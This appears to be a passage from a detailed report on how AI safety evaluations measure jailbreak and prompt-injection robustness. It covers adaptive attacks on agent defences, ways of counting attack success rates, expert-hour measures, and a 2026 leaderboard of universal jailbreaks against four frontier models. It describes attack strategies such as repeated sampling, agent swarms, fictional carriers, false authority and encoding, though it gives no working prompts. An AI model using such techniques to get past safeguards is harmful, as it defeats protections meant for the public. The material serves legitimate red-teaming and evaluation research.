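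Against most of the prompt-injection defences, the researchers used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the planted text up to 800 times. The table compares this search with a single static template on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, and shows the percentage of scenarios in which each attack succeeded.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
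|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

GPT-5 Mini's attack success rate on the static test was 0%, with or without added defences. The adaptive attack broke it in about half to four-fifths of the scenarios, usually within 110 queries when it succeeded. The static test was also misleading about how much the models differ. Without added defences, MetaSecAlign's attack success rate was 5% on the static test, close to GPT-5 Mini's 0% and far from Gemini's 30%. Under adaptive attack it was 96%, close to Gemini's 100%.

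PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

People did better still as a group. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the automated search covered, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario independently, and the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

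The contest also shows how much results from human testers depend on who takes part. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 23.8% after the organisers added the PromptGuard filter. A filter is very unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects the participants and what they had already learned.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work, and they deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. They were not trying to rank the defences. They left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, which suit only some tasks, because attacks on them would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are strong evidence that the published success rates were misleading, but weaker evidence about how much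 a defence helps against an ordinary attacker. The researchers think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

### What stronger attackers have found since

Later studies used different attacks and targets, so none is a strict replication, but their results all show that a score under static attack is a poor guide to a defence's robustness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check the model's output, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was trying to extract secrets planted in the prompt, which code can search for directly. Harmful advice has no fixed wording, so jailbreaks are harder to filter.

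Designers have moved to defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that designers again tested these defences on fixed benchmarks, with attacks chosen before the defences existed.

The attacking model's ability can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Hofer and colleagues ran the same attack on GPT-5 with two attacking models. It succeeded in 0.4% of trials with GPT-5-mini as the attacker and 4.7% with GPT-5. This attack was designed to work across many tasks, and the stronger attacker made much less difference to attacks designed for a single task.

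Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attacked current models with a group of 16 agents that share notes and a list of the best attempts so far. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request. With up to 150 queries per scenario, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79% of scenarios when the attackers ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 31% when they ran on the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

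Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the three weaker Gemini models. A tester with only those attackers would have reported a perfect result. When Argon attacked another copy of itself, the copy resisted in 87% of scenarios, and in 66% when the attacker had up to 320 queries.

Letting the attacker remember what worked can also change the result. In one comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 35% of scenarios when Argon had no stored strategies, but in only 5% when Argon could record what had worked and use it in later scenarios. A real attacker would keep such notes, but using them in a test makes each result depend on the scenarios that came before it.

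Most of the attacker's goals in this study were harmless actions, such as logging a blood-pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to measure whether a model obeys instructions from an untrusted source, separately from whether it recognises harm. A model that obeys a harmless instruction might well refuse a dangerous one, so the figures do not estimate how often attackers could cause damage.

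### The conditions of the test

The system under test is the model plus the safeguards and settings in place when the tester uses it. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and external defences for their main experiments. Without them, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted an attacker running on the open model GLM-5.3 in about 11% of scenarios. In a separate test with the defences on, a version of the same attacker broke the same model in 6 of 80 scenarios. The two figures do not isolate the effect of the defences, because the second test used different scenarios and allowed 25 queries instead of 150. They still show why a report has to specify whether the tester attacked the model alone or with its defences on.

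The **system prompt**, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, can also change the result. *AdversariaLLM* gives the example of a model trained to resist attacks under one system prompt. The model may appear robust but overcautious when tested with that prompt, and less robust but also less overcautious with another.

More reasoning before answering does not reliably make a model safer. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with reasoning on in one travel scenario (12.8% of submissions, against 2.9% with it off) but less often in a scenario set in Slack, a messaging service (10.7% against 28.8%). Differences between participants may explain part of this. It also matters whether the attacker can read the reasoning. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, showing it to the attacker reduced Gemini 3.8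 Flash's resistance from 73% to 61%.

**Temperature** controls how random the model's choice of words is. At the lowest setting, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so a test may miss harmful answers that real users would occasionally get. For this reason, Hofer and colleagues tried each finished attack six times. The **output limit** can affect results just as much, as the work on HarmBench showed. A limit on the number of **turns** rules out attacks that build up over a conversation.

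**Tools** determine what harm an agent can do and how attackers can reach it. In the Slack scenarios that Hofer and colleagues used, one automated attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded in about 67% of trials, but it succeeded much less often in office tasks. Hofer and colleagues warn that an agent may resist an attack because it is incompetent. Gemma3-4B, another small open model, was harder to attack than Qwen3-4B but also worse at its ordinary tasks. A test of agents should therefore report both how often attacks succeed and how well the agent does its ordinary tasks.

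Access to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, lets an attacker compute gradients. Gradients were decisive in attacks on image classifiers but have helped surprisingly little against language models. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient with random guesses, the attack worked at least as well (about 33% success, against 25% with the gradient). Access to the weights matters more because it lets an attacker alter the model itself to stop it refusing. A test that sends the same typed prompts to an open and a closed model doesn't measure this additional risk for the open model.

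Finally, developers can ban accounts, so a search that sends hundreds of variants of one forbidden request works only if nobody notices and cuts it off first. Nasr and colleagues told the companies whose models they used about the contest beforehand, which a real attacker would not do. Tests run with a developer's knowledge or on a special account provide little evidence of how much bans would slow an attacker. They may overstate the risk from a clumsy attacker, though less so from one with many accounts.

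### What a toolkit can hold constant

Testers who report all these conditions can still get different results because of their software. *AdversariaLLM*, released in November 2025, is designed to remove such differences for twelve attack methods. It uses corrected chat templates, the formats that mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. It requires the tester to choose the numerical precision of the model's weights, since rounding them can affect robustness. It also controls the random choices in a test and records all text that reaches the model, including any date that a template inserts automatically.

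Some attacks search directly for a harmful sequence of tokens. Earlier toolkits accepted sequences that no typed message could produce, because neighbouring tokens merge when the model reads the whole text. *AdversariaLLM* rejects these sequences by checking the complete conversation. This and related corrections raised the measured ASR by up to 28% on some models, although the model, the requests and the attack stayed the same.

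Another correction is for batching, which saves time by generating several answers at once but can change what a model writes. When Llama 3.1 8B ran in batches on the usual software, the first 256 tokens of its answer matched what it would have written for the same prompt run alone in only 19% of cases. With the corrected software, they matched in 71%. Different hardware can still produce slightly different results.

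The toolkit also measures the attacker's effort in queries, time and computing operations. It counts the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling many answers to it. Otherwise, it would be hard to compare a method that searches for hours and then sends one prompt with a method that needs no search but sends thousands.

Much of this control requires a copy of the model, so *AdversariaLLM* concentrates on open-weight models. It also assumes that defences are part of the model, so it cannot yet test defences added separately. Outsiders can typically send messages to a closed model and read its replies, while the service adds the template and converts the text to tokens. They cannot hold the hardware, the batching or any hidden instructions and filters constant, or verify that the system stayed the same throughout the test. Kurakin and colleagues could switch off Gemini's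 external defences because they work for its developer. At best, an outsider can record the date, the advertised version and every setting the service exposes, and repeat some of the prompts later to look for changes.

### Equal treatment or a realistic attacker

A static set of attacks tests every model in the same way, and anyone can rerun it, but research on both image and language models shows that it can badly understate the risk. An adaptive attack is closer to what a determined person would do, but its result also depends on the attacker's skill. If two developers each hire their own red team, the model tested by the weaker team may look safer even when it isn't.

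Using one automated attacker for every model reduces this problem. In the study by Kurakin and colleagues, changing the attacker affected the models' scores far more than their broad order. Gemini 4 Argon came first under all four Gemini attackers, and the three open-weight models always resisted in at most 9% of scenarios. Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash changed places, but their scores were always within a few points of each other. A shared adaptive attacker might therefore distinguish models that differ widely in resistance, even though a better attacker would change all their scores.

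To be repeatable, such a test would have to specify the attacking model, its instructions, the number of queries and separate runs, and whether the attacker may use what it learns in one scenario in the next. Other testers would also need access to the attacker, and researchers have good reason not to publish an effective one. Kurakin and colleagues report that almost none of the adaptive attackers in earlier papers can be reproduced, because their makers withheld the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. The only open one they could run broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own broke 6. RobustBench avoids the need to publish every attack by listing the worst known result beside a standard score. This works only if capable people keep attacking the listed models and report what they find.

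## Attack success rate: how counting attempts changes the number

Two testers can use the same requests, attack, system and judge, record identical answers, and still report different attack success rates (ASRs) if they count attempts differently. Readers often cannot tell which count a paper used. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers often defined ASR ambiguously and that researchers often left the calculation out of their published code.

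### Rates per attempt and per attacker goal

Suppose a tester makes *K* attempts at each of *n* attacker goals. Let *xᵢⱼ* equal 1 if the judge counts attempt *j* at goal *i* as a success, and 0 if not. The same verdicts yield several rates:

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot ASR | (1/*n*) Σᵢ *xᵢ₁* | Share of goals reached with a single attempt |
| Rate per attempt | (1/*nK*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢⱼ* | Share of all attempts that succeed |
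| Best-of-*K* ASR | (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *xᵢⱼ* | Share of goals reached by at least one of *K* attempts |

One-shot ASR and best-of-*K* ASR both divide by the number of attacker goals. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. Best-of-10 ASR is also 5% if all the successes fall on the same five goals, but it is 50% if each falls on a different goal.

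Some papers write "Top-1" for best-of-*K* ASR, but the paper on the GPTFuzzer attack used the term for the success rate of the single best jailbreak across all goals. If one jailbreak works on 30 of 100 goals and another works on 30 different ones, the best jailbreak's success rate is 30%, while best-of-2 ASR is 60% because at least one of the two works on 60 goals.

### What repetition alone can do

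Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

For *p* = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts, and 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98 for 392.

The figure of 392 attempts comes from a comparison that Huang and colleagues published and Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang and colleagues had proposed Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. For their own attack, they generated eight answers under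 each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and passed only that answer to the judge. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and generated one answer to the final prompt.

The 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 ASR and the 0.31 is a one-shot ASR, so comparing them cannot show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using 392 of the 500 prompts its search produced along the way.

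They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. Using the same 100 requests, they generated 49 answers per request under every setting and added two temperatures above the original range. On Llama 2 13B Chat, one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while best-of-49 ASR rose sharply with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a slight one. A request with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

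Repeating a plain request can score almost as high as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests published by Chu and colleagues, unmodified, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. The best-of-50 ASR was 0.83. Of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had compared using about as many attempts, the best scored 0.88 on Llama 2 and most of the others scored below 0.6, although a different judge rated the responses. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, however, so 0.83 is a poor estimate of how often repetition defeats a safeguard.

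Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 requests from AdvBench that were more plainly harmful. When they sent each request to Llama 2 7B Chat once, none succeeded according to any of their three judges. They then sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. Best-of-100 ASR was 100% according to keyword matching, 80% according to a trained classifier, 50% according to a language model applying the StrongREJECT rubric, and about 42% according to an informal reading of the answers. A single refusal was therefore weak evidence that the model would keep refusing, but how weak depended heavily on the judge.

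The same formula applies to a judge's false alarms. If a judge mislabels each failed attempt as a success with a probability of 1%, independently each time, then with 50 attempts per goal it will count 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%, of unreached goals as reached.

On newer models, changing the prompt added much more than repetition did. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that makes small random changes to each request. After 500 attempts per request, its ASR on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro was 3.5 to 22 times the ASR from repeating the request unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues recommend always running this comparison, with as many attempts for the unmodified request as for the attack. The difference between the two results shows how much the jailbreak adds.

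Repetition helps only if the attempts differ. When Hughes and colleagues repeated unaltered requests at a temperature of zero, 500 attempts barely raised the ASR. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. A typical result close to 1 means the attempts differed, while one close to 0 means the tester mostly recorded the same answer. The formula also does not apply to adaptive attacks, because their attempts are not independent.

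### Why the average is not enough

In practice *p* varies between requests. If request *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected best-of-*K* ASR is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*K* over all requests. Putting the average *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* generally gives a higher answer. The table shows three invented models, each tested on 100 requests.

| Model | Probability of success per attempt | *K* = 1 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 100 |
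|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for 20 requests, 0 for the other 80 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 0.20 for every request | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| C | 0.05 for every request | 5% | 40% | 99% |

Models A and B have the same one-shot ASR, but with repeated attempts A's stays the same while B's rises to nearly 100%. Model C's one-shot ASR is a quarter of A's, but it exceeds A's from the fifth attempt onwards and is nearly 100% after 100 attempts. An attacker whom the provider bans after two attempts would therefore succeed on more requests with A, while one who can make many attempts would succeed on more with C.

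Rankings of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that made small random changes to the text and one that used a model trained to write jailbreaks. The trained model had the higher one-shot ASR, but the random changes overtook it within 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had reached 93% of the goals and the trained model 75%.

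Nguyen and colleagues found another reversal on Vicuna, a small open model. An attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers per goal, while a science-fiction template scored 32% with one answer. When both were limited to five answers, the template scored 66% and the rewriting attack scored 16%. In the second comparison, the rewriting attack could also start fewer separate searches, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

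A tester does not need a new experiment for each value of *K*. If a tester stores *M* answers to a request and *k* of them are successes, the probability that a random selection of *K* answers includes at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *K*) / C(*M*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With three successes among 100 answers, the probability for *K* = 10 is 27%. Averaging over requests gives the best-of-*K* ASR for every *K* up to *M*. A report can then show the whole curve, and readers can pick the number of attempts that suits their own threat model.

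### How fast the rate grows

Attackers can automate thousands of attempts, often more than a tester can run, so researchers have tried to predict best-of-*K* ASR at large *K* from smaller tests. They write *N* instead of *K* for the number of attempts.

Hughes and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 159 HarmBench requests. The ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.6% for a single unaltered attempt, 41% after 100 altered versions and 78% after 10,000. They read every answer that their judge had flagged, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the rise. Across many models the growth roughly followed a power law,

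−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, or by roughly half for each tenfold increase. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the ASR for text prompts at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although the forecasts were too low for models whose final ASR was high.

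This pattern is odd because the probability of continued failure on any single request, (1 − *p*)^*N*, shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the pattern by the spread of *p* across requests. After *N* attempts, the attack has almost certainly succeeded on every request with *p* well above 1/*N*, and the remaining failures come from requests with a smaller *p*. The growth of the average therefore depends on how many requests have a tiny *p*. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). This also explains why ASR rose faster than a power law on Llama 3 8B, where the attack succeeded on every request within the budget and no group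 of nearly impossible requests slowed the rise.

Feng and colleagues turned the idea into a forecast. They assume that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a parameter α that describes its shape near zero. From a test with *n* attempts per request, the forecast for *N* attempts is

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

If 100 attempts reach 60% of the goals and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. In tests with three attacks, two models and two judges, forecasts from 100 attempts missed the actual ASR at 1,000 attempts by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which estimates each request's *p* separately, missed by 12 points. It sets *p* to zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts, although the true value may only be small.

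In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. In his model the exponent slowly increases with the number of attempts, so a fixed power law fitted to a small test would underestimate ASR at large *N*. This would be consistent with the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues that came out too low. Other researchers had reported that growth eventually becomes exponential, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of requests in the test. His experiments used open models with at most nine billion parameters, and most added noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the text, so they are weaker evidence about the systems that attackers usually face.

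The dispute is hard to settle with small tests because it concerns requests that almost never succeed. A tester who makes 100 attempts cannot distinguish a request with *p* = 0.001 from one with *p* = 0.00001, yet 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success on the first and probably none on the second. A report should therefore label any success rate for more attempts than were tested as a forecast.

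### Hours of expert work

Another approach is to measure how long a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this in partnership with developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked help with biological misuse. On the later one, the work took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

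UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail result would have been the same for all of them. The systems still differed in how many hours it took to find a jailbreak, and these times varied greatly within the same period. Some very recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and on one model a jailbreak for biological misuse took much longer to find than one for other harmful requests. Jailbreaks for open-weight models took very little time to find.

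Counting expert hours also has weaknesses. The result of a single search by one team depends on luck, skill and what the team has learned from earlier systems. The figure measures the time needed to discover a jailbreak, but anyone who later obtains the finished jailbreak can use it in minutes. The hours also depend on the testers' access. For one biosecurity test, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and switched off some protections so that the testers could examine components separately. An outsider without this access would probably need longer.

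More recent results do not extend the series from ten minutes to seven hours. In 2026 UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, released in July, in every round of testing up to launch, some of them within hours, according to Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety document. They had extensive inside information about the system, and the domain was cybersecurity instead of biology. Finding a jailbreak for GPT-5.6 within hours therefore does not show that its safeguards were weaker than those of the system that took seven hours in 2025.

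An attacker's effort can also include computing time. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) converts an attacker's effort into dollars.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, however many attempts attackers make and however expert they are. A safety score therefore needs to be reported with the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

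Even a small rate of wrong refusals can affect many people, because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. System X answers 5% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones, so it gives 50 forbidden answers and wrongly refuses 9,990 requests. System Y answers 2% and refuses 10%, so it gives 20 forbidden answers and wrongly refuses 99,900 requests. Y prevents 30 more forbidden answers than X but wrongly refuses about 90,000 more requests. That may be justified if the forbidden answers would help someone make biological weapons, but hardly if they would only contain insults.

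The amount of useful work that safeguards block also depends on the subject. UK AISI suggests that misuse with few harmless counterparts may be easier to block without this loss. In cybersecurity, however, network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5's safeguards as designed to reduce misuse while preserving legitimate uses. To check such a claim, testers need both the attack success rate and the rate at which the model refuses legitimate requests.

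The harmless requests, such as a question about storing household chemicals safely, should resemble the forbidden ones, since almost any system will answer a request for a cooking recipe. The tester must also measure both rates with the same filters and settings. Otherwise a developer could report the ASR of a strict configuration and the helpfulness of a lenient one.

### What a report must state

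Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to check an ASR, and Chouldechova and colleagues make overlapping recommendations. With the refusal rate added, a report should state at least:

- the version of the system, its system prompt, temperature and filters, and what the attacker could see or change;
- the requests, how the tester chose them, and the policy under which they are harmful;
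- what counts as a success, which judge decided, and how often it errs on each system and attack;
- whether the percentage counts attempts or goals, how many attempts each goal received, and when the tester stopped early;
- whether one jailbreak served every goal, and how much work went into developing the attack;
- the ASR for unmodified requests, with one attempt and with as many as the attack had;
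- the share of comparable harmless requests that the same system refused;
- how much the result varied when the tester repeated the whole test.

The headline result can still be short. An invented example is "best-of-100 ASR of 31% on 200 requests, against 4% for one attempt and 12% for 100 attempts without a jailbreak; 3% of harmless requests refused".

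## One procedure applied to four developers: the AI Security Leaderboard of 2026

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a test that applied the same requests, attacks and judges to the flagship models of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes the method and results. Its headline figure is the number of universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the attacker goals in a domain. It also estimates the cost of finding one.

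### Requests, attacks and judges

The test has 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals, called DeepHarm, are requests for technical details that have little use except to cause harm, with no stated intention. The other half, called Propensity, are less technical and openly malicious.

To write DeepHarm, the team had a jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generate 15 candidate goals for each of 30 topics and remove stated intentions and innocent framings. Three other models rated the candidates, and the team chose six per topic. Two outside specialists then rated whether each goal made scientific sense, was harmful beyond ordinary legitimate use, and could be made to sound innocent without changing its substance. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have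 industrial uses. No specialist reviewed the Propensity goals.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticised an older list because models answered a third to a half of its requests without any jailbreak. FAR.AI's list largely avoids that fault. The team sent each goal ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies passed the judges. Fable 5 answered none of the 360 goals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15.

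For the attacks, Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. They rewrote most of them instead of replaying the published prompts. The techniques are of four kinds:

- 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document.
- 21 add something around it, such as a role for the model to play or a false claim of authority.
- 17 change its form, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image.
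- 6 are fixed follow-up messages, which the tester sends after the first answer.

An attack combines one carrier with any number of additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. That allows more than 100 million combinations, from which the team drew 1,000 at random. One experienced red-teamer chose another 500, based on what tends to work. Both pools cover the 23 carriers about evenly, and every attack is static. In an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave said that many of the most effective techniques are closer to conning a gullible person than to a technical exploit. Almost none of them work alone.

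Three automated judges, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, score each answer from 0 to 1. One rates how fully the answer complies, another how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and the third how much of a checklist of harmful details it covers. An attack counts as a success only if the answer scores at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third, so clumsy compliance that HarmBench would count as a success fails. Requiring all three scores reduces false alarms, but one low score can rule out a real success. The checklists came from answers by the jailbroken DeepSeek model, so an answer can cover the checklist and still be wrong.

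### Three stages of testing

Running 1,500 attacks on 360 goals against four models would take 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI avoided most of these by testing in three stages, separately for each combination of attack, model and domain:

1. The tester tries the attack on eight goals in the domain and keeps it if it succeeds on at least four.
2. The tester tries it on 24 different goals and keeps it if it succeeds on at least 12.
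3. The tester tries it on all 72 goals in the domain. The attack is universal if it succeeds on at least 54.

The first stage needs only 240,000 attempts and discards few good attacks. An attack that the judges would rate successful on 75% of goals has a 97% chance of passing the first stage and is almost certain to pass the second. An attack with a 25% success rate has an 11% chance of passing the first stage and less than a 1% chance of passing the second.

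The final threshold excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works on 70% of goals does not count, and neither does one that reliably gets the single answer a particular criminal needs. The interview with Gleave also covered the possibility that researchers underrate such targeted jailbreaks.

### Two models broke often and two did not break

The table counts every attack that was universal in at least one domain.

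| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The gap between Grok and Gemini is larger than chance in drawing the random attacks can explain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of these attacks that are universal is 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

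The expert's choices raised the share of universal attacks from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini, although the expert did not tailor them to any model or domain. The expert's jailbreaks also worked in several domains more often than random ones did. The ten combinations of these two models and five domains ranked in almost the same order by average success rate under random and expert-chosen attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues infer that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently and did not find new ones. But both pools of attacks use the same 67 techniques, so the expert had little opportunity to find different weaknesses.

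FAR.AI also tested three earlier models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Grok 4.3 had ten in biology, all among the expert-chosen attacks, while Grok 4.5 had none in biology. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

Without a jailbreak, the models refused all the goals that openly stated a malicious purpose, but The Cognitive Revolution reports that these were barely harder to jailbreak than the technical ones. Gleave's charitable explanation is that developers do not bother to defend against stated intent because an attacker can rephrase the request.

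### Two ways of pricing a jailbreak

The table's figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are FAR.AI's spending on random search against each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. That overstates the result, because $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

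An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who takes attacks from the pool in random order and screens each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops at the first attack that passes. The estimate multiplies four factors:

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V*/*W*) × *r*.

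- **Price per attempt** (*c*) is the average cost of the text sent and received, at the developer's prices. A developer that doubled its prices would therefore appear twice as hard to break.
- **Attempts per attack** depend on *s*, the average probability that an attack passes the screen. The longer test has 103 requests because that is enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence.
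- **Attacks tried** is the size of the pool, *V*, divided by *W*, the sum of every attack's probability of passing both tests. Borderline attacks add less than one to *W*. An attack measured at exactly 75% adds only a little over a third, because the calculation marks it down slightly and it would then often fail the longer test.
- **Redundancy** (*r*) raises the cost when the successful attacks share most of their techniques, so that ten near-copies of one idea count as little more than one.

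Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of 1,000 attacks pass the screen, *W* is 20 and *r* is 2. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per attack and tries 50 attacks, so the estimate is 0.10 × 12.75 × 50 × 2, or about $128. An attacker who skips the screen makes 103 attempts per attack and pays $1,030.

The redundancy factor is meant for an attacker who draws at random from the pool, but it does not suit that case. If 20 of the 1,000 attacks in a pool work, the attacker needs the same number of attempts on average to get a first success, whether the 20 are alike or different. The factor makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with a different pool, where an idea shared by all 20 may be rarer.

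The estimates for the two weaker models are as follows:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
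| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Grok's weakest domain depends on which measure is used. Its average cost per jailbreak is lowest in cyber, at $24, but the estimated cost of a first jailbreak is higher in cyber than in the other three domains where it was jailbroken. Many near-identical or borderline jailbreaks in cyber would explain this, since the average counts each in full and the estimate does not.

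### The $14,200 ceiling

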